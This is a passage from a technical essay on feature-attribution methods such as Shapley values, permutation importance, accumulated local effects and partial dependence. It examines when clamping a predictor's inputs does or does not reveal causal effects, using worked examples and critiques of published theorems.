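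Chen and colleagues also got much the same benefit by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated inputs. Marginal values then recovered more of the true genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. Marginal values had therefore missed true genes at least partly because the lasso had selected arbitrarily among similar genes, and marginal averaging reflected that selection.

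Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, also holds that the choice of distribution depends on who is asking and why. He adds a third option, the distribution the other inputs would have after a real intervention, which requires a causal graph to work out. He considers each of the three "the right answer to a different question". This seems correct, and it removes much of the dispute. Marginal averaging suits an auditor who wants to know what the code responds to, though looking at individual clamps is better. Someone who wants to know what can be inferred about an input from the outputs needs conditional averaging. Neither rule by itself gives the effect of a change in the world.

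Even when the two rules agree, the answer can still depend on what stays fixed. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, gives an example with two independent random signs, X₁ and X₂, each +1 or −1. A program that returns X₂ ignores X₁. But suppose that X₂ is the product of X₁ and another random sign, X₂′. A second program that multiplies X₁ by X₂′ gives the same output in every case, yet flipping X₁ alone now flips the output. The two rules agree for each program because its inputs are independent. The programs respond differently because clamping X₁ holds X₂ fixed in the first and X₂′ fixed in the second.

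### Where the data leave the predictor free

The drawback of marginal averaging is that it evaluates the predictor off-support, on combinations of inputs that never occur in the data, where training didn't constrain the outputs. Suppose that x₁ always equals x₂ in the data and that the right prediction is their common value. The three predictors in the table all fit this data perfectly. The table shows how each responds when both inputs start at 3 and an analyst clamps x₁ to 4.

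| Predictor | Output before | Output after | Influence of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| x₂ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 1/2 |

These predictors belong to a larger family. For any number c, x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁) also predicts the data perfectly, and the influence of x₁ is 1 − c. With c = −99, raising x₁ by 1 with x₂ fixed raises the output by 100. No amount of data of this kind could favour one value of c over another.

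Conditional averaging gives the same result for every predictor in the family because it uses only cases in which x₁ and x₂ are equal. This is an advantage for a scientist, since the differences between these predictors have nothing to do with the data, but a serious fault for an auditor. One predictor ignores x₁ and another is highly sensitive to it, so a typing error in the x₁ field would not affect the first predictor's output but could change the second's substantially.

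In practice, inputs are rarely exactly equal, and the predictor's form and training method determine what it predicts for input combinations missing from the data. Hooker and Mentch measured the effect on permutation importance, a common score for how much the predictor's error grows when one column of the data is shuffled. They generated ten inputs and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five inputs all had a weight of 1, so their importance scores should tie. The researchers averaged results over 50 simulations of 2,000 cases each.

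When the inputs were independent, linear models, random forests and neural networks all ranked them correctly. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still ranked the inputs correctly, but the forests and networks ranked those two above the three other inputs with the same weight as them, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. In a variant of the test, larger samples reduced this distortion, and removed it when the correlation was weak.

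A smaller simulation shows where the distortion comes from. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had no effect but was strongly correlated with x₁. The data lie along the diagonal of a square, leaving two corners empty. Shuffling x₂ scatters the test points over the whole square. In an empty corner, a decision tree predicts the average of training cases from one end of the diagonal or the other, so some trees change their prediction when x₂ changes. Neural networks fail differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them and found that their predictions varied much more from network to network in the empty corners than near the data.

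For an auditor, the score is valid because the forest does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, and the shuffling detects that response. But it would be a mistake to take the score as evidence of how the forest treats realistic cases, or of whether x₂ affects the outcome.

Hooker and Mentch recommend other scores, computed by redrawing a column from its distribution given the other columns, or by dropping or shuffling it and training a new model. In their simulations, these scores agreed with one another, but all rated the two correlated inputs lower than their weights alone would suggest, because either input can partly replace the other. The scores measure the information an input adds to the others. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but unimportant when the researchers shuffled it and retrained the forest, presumably because other columns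 could replace it.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of shuffling in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and propose three replacements, including a new form of conditional importance. The problem also occurs outside tabular data, since overwriting values inside a neural network can produce combinations that never arise in normal use.

### Keeping clamps close to the data

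Apley's solution, accumulated local effects, uses clamps that are too small to take a case far from where it started. It works as follows:

1. Divide the range of the input into narrow intervals.
2. For each case in an interval, clamp the input to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, and subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest.

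Like conditional averaging, the method uses only cases where the input already has roughly the right value. But it averages differences between outputs, so anything the other inputs contribute on their own cancels out. For the predictor x₁ + x₂², the term x₂² is the same at both edges of the interval, so the curve for x₁ correctly rises by 1 per unit.

Apley tested this on 200 cases scattered narrowly around the line x₂ = x₁, with an outcome of x₁ + x₂² plus noise. He trained 50 neural networks, each on a fresh sample. Networks of this design predicted well, explaining between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variation in cross-validation, close to the theoretical figure of 97.2%. Yet many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful, while the accumulated curves were close to the truth every time. Accumulated curves also need only two runs of the predictor per case, compared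 with 50 for a partial dependence curve drawn at 50 points.

It relies on some scatter in the data. If x₁ and x₂ are exactly equal, even a tiny clamp goes off-support, and the curves for the three predictors in the table have slopes of 1, 0 and 1/2, as before.

An accumulated local effects curve can be hard to interpret when the effect of one input depends on another. For a predictor that multiplies two positively correlated inputs centred on zero, the partial dependence curve is flat and the accumulated curve is U-shaped, although in any single case the output changes in a straight line as one input varies and the other stays fixed. Apley says it is unclear which curve is more meaningful and advises looking at the two inputs together. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) extends the approach from curves to importance scores, on the grounds that marginal and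 conditional scores often differ drastically for highly correlated inputs and both have serious shortcomings.

### Ruling out impossible combinations

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, August 2026) aims to remove impossible inputs without estimating a full conditional distribution. Many datasets come from databases with strict rules, and RelShap finds these rules and averages only over combinations that obey them. In the paper's example, a loan applicant's age determines a second column, life stage. Ordinary SHAP combines an age of 35 with the life stage "older", which no applicant could have. For one rejected applicant, SHAP ranked life stage as the main reason, with a credit of 0.23, while RelShap gave it zero and ranked age first.

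To check the method against a known answer, the team wrote a predictor that outputs 1 for anyone over 50 and 0 for everyone else. They added a term that depends on life stage but is active only when age and life stage contradict each other. This term never affects a real applicant. The researchers then counted how many of the groups of inputs used in the calculation led to a contradiction:

| Method | Groups leading to a contradiction |
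|---|---|
| SHAP with marginal averaging | 31.8% |
| SHAP restricted to an estimate of where the data lie | 5.1% |
| SHAP with estimated conditional averaging | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

As the hidden term grew, marginal SHAP ranked life stage first more often. The two methods in the middle of the table were steadier but still wrong in a substantial share of cases. RelShap always ranked age first. On nine other datasets, standard methods also broke at least one rule in an average of 64% to 74% of groups, even when only the simplest type of rule was checked.

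Lee and colleagues count crediting life stage as an error, which is right if the question is why real applicants get their results. But the program contains code that reads life stage, and an auditor looking for hidden behaviour would want to find that code. Kumar and colleagues point out that someone can deliberately build a model to look harmless on the unnatural inputs that a probe uses.

RelShap can also credit an input that the program doesn't use. Suppose a program uses only life stage. Fixing an applicant's age at 35 forces the life stage to "middle", so age alone determines the output, and the two inputs share the credit equally. This is Janzing's example again, with age as the unused input. The rules may also be wrong, since RelShap extracts some of them from the data, and a rule can hold in a small dataset without holding in general. The proposal is a clear improvement for people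 who want explanations confined to possible cases, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about unused inputs.

### When the credits mislead under either rule

Some failures of Shapley values do not come from correlated inputs. Suppose a predictor with a single input computes x² − x, and the values −0.8 and 0.8 are equally common in the data. Its average output is 0.64. At x = 1 the output is 0, so the credit to x is −0.64, which seems to show that a high x lowers the output. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.11. The two rules agree here because there are no other inputs to average over. The credit is misleading because it compares this case with distant ones, while the user wants to know what a small change would do.

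*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows that such cases are common. If the coefficient of x² in this predictor is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the credit has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under the paper's conditions. For richer predictors such as neural networks, the paper's result about random guessing rests on the stronger fact that, for any behaviour near a given case and any amount of credit, some predictor has both. A user therefore can't tell from the credit alone whether raising an input would raise the output.

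The paper also tests whether networks trained on real data avoid the problem. For each of eight standard datasets, the researchers trained ten networks to similar accuracy from different random starts. They then tested whether SHAP and integrated gradients could be used to determine which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. To find the true answers, they set the input to 20 values around its original one and kept the other inputs fixed. Both methods were close to random guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did well on images.

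The paper recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know about the predictor, then running it many times. For a question about one input in one case, this means clamping that input at a series of values across the range of interest, without averaging over the other inputs.

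## When a clamp also gives a causal effect in the world

The result of a clamp is sometimes also the effect of changing the real thing, but clamps alone can never show that it is. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A perfect predictor depends only on the joint distribution of the data, which records how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. For a numerical outcome, the perfect predictor is E[Y | X], the average outcome among cases with the given inputs.
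2. The result of a clamp depends only on the predictor. An average over cases also depends on how the inputs are distributed, but that is part of the joint distribution.
3. Systems with different causal effects can have the same joint distribution.

If two systems have the same distribution, every clamp gives the same result for both. If their causal effects differ, any rule that infers causal effects from clamp results must be wrong about at least one of them.

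For example, suppose that A and Y are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Either of these systems could have produced them:

A causes Y: A = N₁, Y = 0.5A + N₂

Y causes A: Y = N₁, A = 0.5Y + N₂

Here N₁ and N₂ are independent normal noise with variances of 1 and 0.75. In both systems, A and Y each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, so the joint distribution is the same. The best predictor of Y is therefore 0.5A in both, and a clamp that raises A by one unit adds 0.5 to the forecast. Raising the real A by one unit adds 0.5 to Y in the first system and nothing in the second. *DRCFS* (Quinzan, Soleymani and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar pair to show that an analyst cannot identify the causes of an outcome from observations without assuming that the outcome affects none of the inputs.

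Real predictors, which are imperfect and learn from finite samples, can't tell the two systems apart. Samples from the two systems look alike, so the predictors trained on them do too. An analyst who reports an effect of 0.25 will be wrong by 0.25 in either system, and any other answer is further off in one of them. More flexible predictors have the same problem. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) points out that a neural model can match the observed distribution and still give different results under intervention.

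In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any method that only observes, the worst-case error about interventions is at least half of the largest disagreement between systems that fit the data. More data of the same kind cannot remove that error. Their theorem covers cases in which the learner knows which variables affect which but some combinations of values never occur, so knowing the causal graph is not always enough to predict the effect of an intervention.

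### Data that reveal a direction

One objection is that data can reveal the direction of causation when the variables are not normally distributed. Suppose that A and N are independent random signs, each +1 or −1, and that Y = A + N. Subtracting A from Y leaves N, which is independent of A. In the other direction, the best forecast of A is Y/2, and its error depends on Y. The error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and either +1 or −1 when Y is 0. A model of the form "cause plus independent noise" therefore fits in only one direction. LiNGAM uses this kind of asymmetry, and *FADO* (2026) describes its effects as identified under linear causal models with non-Gaussian noise.

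However, a system in which Y causes A can produce the same data. Let Y be −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Then let A be −1 if Y is −2, +1 if Y is 2, and −1 or +1 with equal probability if Y is 0. Only the assumption about the form of the equations rules this system out. That assumption may be reasonable, but the clamp contributes nothing to the conclusion, because the perfect predictor of Y is A in both systems, and changing the clamped value of A from −1 to +1 raises its output by 2 in both.

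Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, notes that independence tests cannot determine the causal direction between just two variables, and that methods which always choose a direction make many mistakes. One of these methods trains neural networks to imitate the data under different candidate graphs. For one true arrow, this method found the right direction in 54 of 100 runs and the reverse in 35.

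### The back-door criterion

With enough knowledge of the causal graph, a clamp can give a real effect. Zhao and Hastie noticed that partial dependence has the same form as a formula that Pearl published in 1993 for working out causal effects from observations:

PD(v) = average over cases of f(v, other inputs)

E[Y | do(X = v)] = average over cases of E[Y | X = v, other inputs]

If f is the perfect predictor, the right-hand sides are identical. Pearl's formula, called back-door adjustment, is valid if the other inputs meet two conditions:

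- None of them is a descendant of X, meaning something that X affects directly or indirectly.
- Together they block every back-door path between X and Y. A back-door path is a series of linked arrows, pointing in any direction, that begins with an arrow into X.

Back-door paths carry associations that do not come from the effect of X. At the coast, the only such path is Sales ← Heat → Drownings, and including heat as an input blocks it. A collider, a variable that two arrows on a path point into, blocks that path unless the analyst holds the collider or one of its descendants fixed.

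Adding an input can therefore do harm by opening a back-door path. Zhao and Hastie give a graph with the back-door paths X₁ ← X₄ → Y and X₁ ← X₃ → X₄ ← X₅ → Y. Holding X₄ fixed blocks the short path but opens the long one, because X₄ is a collider on it. Holding X₃ or X₅ fixed as well blocks the long path again.

The formula also needs an accurate predictor. If the trained model ignores the column for a common cause, perhaps because another column carries similar information, clamping gives the wrong effect, just as it would if nobody had recorded that cause. Buijsman argues that effects read directly from ordinary predictive models are systematically biased because these models ignore how other variables affect the treatment. That claim is too strong for a perfect predictor that meets the back-door criterion, since the formula then gives the right answer without a model of the treatment,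 but it is a fair warning about trained predictors. One remedy is double machine learning, which fits a second model to predict the treatment.

Finally, the data need overlap, also called positivity, which means that the value v must occur alongside every combination of the other inputs that enters the average. The coastal records lack overlap because no cool week has sales of 3,000. When researchers assign X at random, nothing else affects it, so there are no back-door paths. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, show that under random assignment X has no statistical association with Y exactly when it has no causal effect on Y, provided the values of interest all occur.

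### The criterion in practice

Dassen, in *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, tested the match on simulated data, where the true effect was known from the equations. He trained random forests on samples of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases with three levels of noise, running each combination 20 times. When a second input was a common cause of X and Y, and so satisfied the criterion, the partial dependence curves were close to the true intervention curves, except that they were too flat at the extremes of X, where there was little data. The curves also matched when the second input was irrelevant, apart from some curvature at the extremes in the smallest samples.

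Zhao and Hastie applied the idea to the Boston housing data, which cover 506 areas. They trained a random forest, a gradient boosting machine and a set of Bayesian regression trees to study how nitrogen oxide pollution affects the median house price. The partial dependence curves were roughly level until pollution reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then fell. In the random forest, nearly all the curves for individual areas dropped at the same point.

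To read this as a causal effect, Zhao and Hastie assumed that pollution affects none of the other inputs and that those inputs block every back-door path. The first assumption is doubtful because dirty air may drive richer households away, which would change another input, the share of poorer residents. The second could also fail, and Zhao and Hastie say the drop might come from a common cause missing from the data.

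The online news example is easier to defend. The data cover 39,797 articles with 58 inputs, including how positive or negative the title is. Publishers usually settle the title late, so the other features are more likely to affect it than the reverse. Articles with strongly worded titles had up to 30% more shares, but the title's effect as estimated by partial dependence was no more than 10%.

A predictor can be inaccurate even when the causal graph seems clear. For a dataset of 398 car models, Zhao and Hastie treated acceleration as a result of the other recorded features. Its effect on fuel economy appeared small in all three types of predictor, but the trend differed between them. At least one predictor must have been wrong about the average outcome, and the causal graph could not be used to tell which.

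### Three ways to get the wrong effect

Each of the following systems breaks one of the conditions. Every noise term and every variable without its own equation has variance 1, and every predictor is perfect.

| System | Equations | Best predictor of Y | Clamp effects | True total effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause | A = U + noise; Y = U + noise | A/2 | A: 0.5 | A: 0 |
| Mediator | M = A + noise; Y = M + noise | M | A: 0; M: 1 | A: 1; M: 1 |
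| Effect used as an input | Y = A + noise; D = Y + noise | (A + D)/2 | A: 0.5; D: 0.5 | A: 1; D: 0 |

In the hidden-cause system, the predictor's only input is A, which has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1 with Y, so the best slope is 1/2. Changing A in the world does not change Y, because U produces the whole association. If U were also an input, the best predictor would be U, and clamping A would correctly give an effect of 0.

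In the mediator system, A affects Y only through M. Once the predictor has M, A adds no information, so clamping A doesn't change the prediction. But raising the real A by one unit raises M by one unit, which raises Y by one unit. Raskutti and colleagues use the same chain to show that a variable can be useless for prediction, given the other inputs, and still have a causal effect.

The clamp's result of 0 is still correct for a different estimand, the controlled direct effect of A, which is the effect of changing A while holding M fixed. The total effect and the controlled direct effect can have opposite signs. In the Boston data, prices are higher further from the city's employment centres, and Zhao and Hastie think this total effect is probably indirect, perhaps through crime. When they clamped distance and held the other inputs fixed, predicted prices fell with distance, mainly in areas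 very close to the centres.

Dassen's simulations of the mediator system also show that real predictors may not give the expected 0. The true slope was positive, but the partial dependence curves sloped downwards in four of the nine combinations of sample size and noise. When A affected Y both directly and through the mediator, the curves rose, but much less than the true intervention curve.

In the third system, D is a consequence of Y, like a symptom of a disease. Given A alone, the best forecast of Y is A. D is a second reading of Y with equally large noise, so the best forecast given both A and D is their average. This halves the apparent effect of A and makes D appear to affect Y, although it doesn't.

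Checking predictive accuracy would not reveal the last two problems. When A is the only input, the perfect predictor in both systems outputs A, so the clamp effect is 1, which is the true total effect. Adding M in one system cuts the mean squared error from 2 to 1, and adding D in the other cuts it from 1 to 0.5. A developer who keeps every input that improves the forecast would therefore add M or D, and the clamp effect would no longer equal the total effect.

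An effect used as an input can also make a harmless factor look protective. In an example from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and it is unrelated to what they ate. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a reading of 130, a perfect predictor gives a probability of diabetes of about 87% if the patient ate 40 units of carbohydrate, but only about 1% if the patient ate 80. The inference is sound because a large breakfast can explain the high reading without diabetes. But eating more would not protect anyone from diabetes. Glucose is a collider, so holding it fixed creates an association between breakfast and diabetes.

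### Direct effects without the full graph

The back-door criterion gives a total effect, and it requires an analyst to know which inputs the clamped one affects. An analyst who wants only direct effects can do with less. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, prove that a clamp in a single case equals the controlled direct effect of that input if two conditions hold:

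- Every direct cause of the outcome is an input.
- The outcome affects none of the inputs.

The predictor must also be accurate. The result holds because the direct causes determine the probabilities of the outcome, whether they took their values naturally or somebody set them. The analyst doesn't need to know how the inputs affect one another, and hidden variables don't invalidate the result unless they are direct causes of the outcome. In the mediator system, clamping gives 0 for A and 1 for M, and both are correct as direct effects.

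Cheng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, extend this approach to averages. For inputs that are either 0 or 1, they define the average model intervention effect as

AMIE = average over cases of [f(Xᵢ = 1, other inputs) − f(Xᵢ = 0, other inputs)]

This is the partial dependence at 1 minus the partial dependence at 0. Their first theorem is that, in systems with no hidden variables where the outcome affects none of the inputs, the AMIE of an input is non-zero if and only if the input is a direct cause of the outcome. The theorem assumes that the predictor gives the exact probabilities of the outcome. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that the data contain only the independences that the causal graph implies, and none that arise by numerical coincidence.

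The theorem is useful in practice because it requires little causal knowledge. For example, biologists may know that gene activity affects a protein without knowing how the genes affect each other. For m inputs, they only have to establish that each input comes before the outcome, rather than the order within each of the roughly m²/2 pairs of inputs.

### Hidden direct causes

Cheng and colleagues sort hidden direct causes of the outcome by their relation to the recorded inputs. An input that affects the hidden cause is an activator (X → U → Y), and an input that the hidden cause affects is a proxy (X ← U → Y). A hidden cause with no activator or proxy is standalone. They state in their second theorem that when no hidden cause is standalone, activators and proxies have a non-zero AMIE, as observed direct causes do.

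The difference between activators and proxies matters to anyone planning an intervention, because changing an activator changes the outcome through the hidden cause, while changing a proxy may do nothing. When nobody records the temperature, ice cream sales are a proxy for heat, so the drownings formula would count as a success under this theorem. The paper treats proxies as suitable substitutes for the hidden causes when explaining a model, which is reasonable, but the AMIE of a proxy is not the effect that changing the proxy would have on the outcome.

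A third theorem lists the other inputs that can have a non-zero AMIE:

1. An input that affects a proxy.
2. An input that shares a hidden cause with a proxy.
3. An input connected to the outcome by an inducing path, on which every other observed variable is a collider and also a cause of the outcome, directly or indirectly. A slightly looser kind of path counts too.

A small system shows how the first can happen. Let P = B + U + noise and Y = U + noise, with U hidden. B is independent of Y, but subtracting B from P gives a better estimate of U. The best predictor is (P − B)/2, so B has a clamp effect of −0.5. By a fourth theorem, the first two kinds are detectable because such an input is independent of the outcome on its own, as B is here. That leaves only inputs on inducing paths, which seem to be uncommon in random graphs. The researchers counted between 2 and 10 cases per 100 graphs with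 four hidden variables.

Standalone hidden causes don't rule out a causal reading, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues say. If Y = X + U, and U is independent of every input, then U acts as noise. The best predictor is therefore X plus a constant, and its clamp effect of 1 is correct. Such a cause lowers accuracy and makes small effects harder to detect, but it doesn't bias the average effect.

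### What the simulations measured

To test the theorems, the researchers generated random graphs with 40, 60 or 80 variables and drew datasets from them, with 10,000 cases each in the first experiment. They trained logistic regressions and random forests on these datasets, then compared the inputs with non-zero AMIE to the true direct causes.

| Hidden variables | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| None | Close to 100% |
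| Two to six, none standalone | 84% to 99% |
| Two to six, all standalone | 69% to 86% |

With hidden variables that were not standalone, activators and proxies counted as correct answers.

The paper gives the consistency score as |S₁ ∪ S₂| / |S₁|, where S₁ is the set of true causes and S₂ is the set of inputs with a non-zero AMIE. This cannot be the formula behind the results, because the union is at least as large as S₁ and the score could never fall below 100%. The figures make sense if the union sign should be an intersection, so that the score is the share of true causes found. One of the paper's tables labels its column "Rec Rate", presumably for recall.

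Recall does not penalise false positives. If 3 of 39 inputs are true causes, a method that flags all 39 has 100% recall. The high scores therefore support the claim that direct causes have a non-zero AMIE, but they do not test whether other inputs have an AMIE of zero. The paper attributes the lower scores with hidden variables to false discoveries on inducing paths, but false discoveries cannot lower recall, so the predictors must have missed some true causes.

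### Two models with the same accuracy

The researchers also used Insurance, a standard artificial network of variables about drivers, cars and claims. The outcome was the cost for the insured car, and its direct causes were the damage to the car, the car's value and theft. Each category of each variable became a separate yes-or-no column, making 80 columns in all. A logistic regression and a random forest both reached 98.6% accuracy.

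Their AMIE rankings were quite different. In the logistic regression, the top six columns all concerned damage or theft. In the forest, the top three concerned damage, and columns for severe and moderate accidents came next, ahead of theft, even though accidents do not directly cause the cost. The AMIE for a severe accident was 0.173 in the forest and 0.015 in the logistic regression.

Only one function gives the exact probabilities, so at least one of these models violated the theorem's assumption about the predictor, and we can't tell which from their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues sensibly suggest that experts who already know the direct causes could use the AMIE to choose between equally accurate models, but this is different from discovering causes.

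The paper also concludes that the AMIE ranking was closer to the truth than rankings by the models' own importance scores or by a measure based on Shapley values. For the logistic regression, the AMIE's top ten contained six columns belonging to true causes, while the other two rankings had four each. But those six covered only two of the three causes, damage and theft, and missed the car's value. The four columns in the ranking by regression coefficients covered all three.

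Because each damage category has its own column, clamping one column can also create an impossible input. A car belongs to exactly one category, so clamping "severe damage" to 1 for an undamaged car without changing the other columns describes a car that is both severely damaged and undamaged. Such inputs are off-support, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them.

On Water, a second artificial network, the two models were 82.3% and 85.0% accurate, and fewer direct causes appeared near the top. The researchers suggest that the lower accuracy weakened the link between the AMIE and the causes.

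### A direct cause with an average effect of zero

The first theorem is false as stated, because effects in different cases can cancel. Suppose that X₂ is 1 half of the time. X₁ is 1 with probability 0.9 when X₂ is 1, and with probability 0.5 when X₂ is 0. Y is 1 if X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 if they match, except that noise reverses the result 10% of the time. A perfect predictor then gives these probabilities that Y is 1:

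| | X₁ = 0 | X₁ = 1 | Effect of X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ = 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| X₂ = 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

X₁ is a direct cause, and changing it has a large effect in every case. But the effect is 0.8 for one value of X₂ and −0.8 for the other, and each value occurs in half of the cases, so the AMIE of X₁ is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.

The example satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions. It has no hidden variables, Y affects neither input, and the predictor is exact. Its graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so faithfulness requires every pair to be dependent, both alone and given the third variable, and every pair is. For instance, Y is 1 in about 39% of cases with X₁ = 1 and 23% of cases with X₁ = 0. If the inputs were independent fair coins, X₁ and Y would be independent when considered alone, which would violate faithfulness.

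The error is in the proof in the paper's Appendix B. If X₁ is a direct cause, faithfulness implies that Y still depends on X₁ given the other inputs. This is the proof's only basis for a non-zero AMIE. But this dependence only guarantees an effect for some values of the other inputs, and the average over all values can still be zero. The proof of the second theorem has the same error.

With no hidden variables and an exact predictor, a non-zero AMIE identifies a direct cause, although an AMIE of zero does not rule one out. The average can be non-zero only if the effect is non-zero somewhere, so Y must depend on the input given the others. The graph must then have an arrow between that input and Y, and it must point to Y because Y affects none of the inputs.

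To repair the theorem, Cheng and colleagues would need to add a condition that effects do not cancel. This condition would hold if each direct cause pushed the outcome in only one direction wherever it had an effect. Experts could sometimes defend this assumption from their knowledge of the subject, but the XOR-like rule in the example violates it.

The back-door formula still holds in the example. X₂ is a common cause of X₁ and Y, and adjusting for it blocks the only back-door path from X₁. Partial dependence correctly shows that the average causal effect of X₁ is zero, but it would be a mistake to infer that X₁ has no effect in any individual case.

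The effects cancel exactly only by coincidence. If X₂ were 1 in 51% of cases, the AMIE would be −0.016, which an analyst working with a finite sample could easily mistake for zero, even though X₁ changes the probability by 0.8 in every case. Raskutti and colleagues discuss similar cancellation in Shapley values that use real interventions. They know of no general condition that rules it out, and no evidence that it is common in practice.

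Measures that ignore the sign avoid the problem. The average absolute clamp effect of X₁ is 0.8. Quinzan and colleagues instead test for direct causes with the average of a squared difference:

χ = E[(E[Y | all inputs] − E[Y | all inputs except X₁])²]

Squares cannot cancel, and in the example χ is about 0.11. Quinzan and colleagues prove that χ is non-zero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the outcome, under two conditions. The outcome must equal a function of its direct causes plus noise independent of all the inputs, and it must not affect any of the inputs. The inputs may share hidden causes with one another, but not with the outcome.

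## Information that makes causal effects recoverable

Different causal systems can produce the same data, so clamping the inputs of a predictor trained on that data cannot show which system produced it. Experiments, a causal graph or data from several environments can each help narrow down the candidate systems, but each requires its own assumptions.

### Experiments in the training data

In the hidden-cause system, U affects both A and Y, but A has no effect on Y. A predictor trained on ordinary records nevertheless outputs A/2. If researchers instead set A at random while collecting the data, A is independent of U and carries no information about Y. The best predictor then gives the same output for every value of A, so the clamp correctly gives 0.

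Mixing experimental and ordinary data is less reliable. If researchers randomise A in half of the cases, and A has the same distribution in both halves, the best predictor is A/4 and the clamp effect is 0.25. To recover the causal effect, the predictor needs a second input that marks the randomised cases, so that it can learn A/2 for ordinary cases and a constant for randomised ones. The analyst then sets the marker to "randomised" before clamping A.

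Randomising A removes every back-door path from A to Y, but holding the other inputs fixed can still give the wrong total effect. In the mediator system, A affects M and M affects Y, so the best predictor outputs M whether or not A was randomised. Clamping A while holding M fixed therefore changes the prediction by 0, although the total effect is 1. The clamp gives the total effect only if the developer leaves every input that A affects out of the predictor. Randomising A also doesn't help recover the effects of inputs that weren't randomised.

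### Passing a change through a causal graph

If the analyst knows how the inputs affect one another, M can stay in the predictor. Rather than holding M fixed, the analyst gives it the value it would have after the change in A. For a case with A = 2 and M = 2.5, this works as follows:

1. Find the part of M that A does not explain: 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.
2. Set A to 3.
3. Recompute M, keeping the unexplained part: 3 + 0.5 = 3.5.
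4. Run the predictor on the new inputs. Its output rises from 2.5 to 3.5.

The increase of 1 is the true total effect of A. To get it, the analyst needed the arrow from A to M and the equation for M. The analyst can estimate the equation from data if the arrow is right and A and M have no hidden common cause.

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, draw curves in this way. In their invented example, parental income P ranges from 0 to 1.5 and affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

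F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

For a predictor that has learned the salary equation exactly, raising income P from 0.5 to 1 with funding fixed lowers the predicted salary by 0.75. But the same rise in income increases average funding from 0.25 to 2, so the predicted salary rises by 1 if funding is allowed to change too. A partial dependence plot shows only the fall, and Loftus and colleagues prove that such plots always show direct effects on the prediction. They add a "total dependence plot" to show the full response. An analyst who isn't sure whether income affects funding can plot the range between the curves for the two possible causal graphs.

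The method is easier to use because it needs a causal model of only the inputs. But this also means that its curves show how the predictor's output responds to a real change in an input, and the actual outcome may respond differently. For a random forest trained on the salary data, the plot accurately showed that the forest predicted higher salaries for higher parental income at fixed funding, although the true direct effect is negative.

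Even the best possible predictor can respond to a change that has no effect on the outcome. In the system where A affects Y and Y affects D, the best predictor of Y is (A + D)/2. Raising A by 1 raises both Y and D by 1 on average, so the prediction also rises by 1. Raising D by 1 doesn't change A or Y, but the prediction still rises by 0.5. For example, if Y were an infection and D the fever it causes, a pill that lowered only the fever would lower the predictor's estimate of the infection without changing the infection itself.

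For a perfect predictor, the two responses agree on average if, given the same values of the other inputs, the expected outcome is the same whether A happened to equal 3 or somebody set it to 3. The hidden-cause system does not meet this condition, and a graph of the inputs alone would not show that.

### Causal Shapley values

Analysts can also use a causal graph when dividing the credit for a prediction. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the payoff of a group of inputs S as

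v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues apply the same formula to the program's copies of the features, which gives marginal averaging. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the true features, so the other inputs can change in response.

For example, a model might predict bicycle rentals from temperature and ignore the season. For an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13°C, marginal Shapley values give identical explanations, even though 13°C is warm for winter. Causal Shapley values credit the season for its effect on the temperature.

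The credits depend on the direction of the arrows. Suppose that a predictor outputs x₂ and ignores x₁, that the two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.8, and that both equal 1 in the case at hand. Each cell gives the credit to x₁ and then to x₂:

| Relation between the inputs | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ affects x₂ | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| x₂ affects x₁ | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
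| A hidden cause affects both | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Each affects the other | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |

The joint distribution is the same in every row, so the analyst has to use other knowledge to choose a row. In the first row, setting x₁ before x₂ raises the expected output by 0.8 and setting it after x₂ adds nothing, so the average over the two orders is 0.4.

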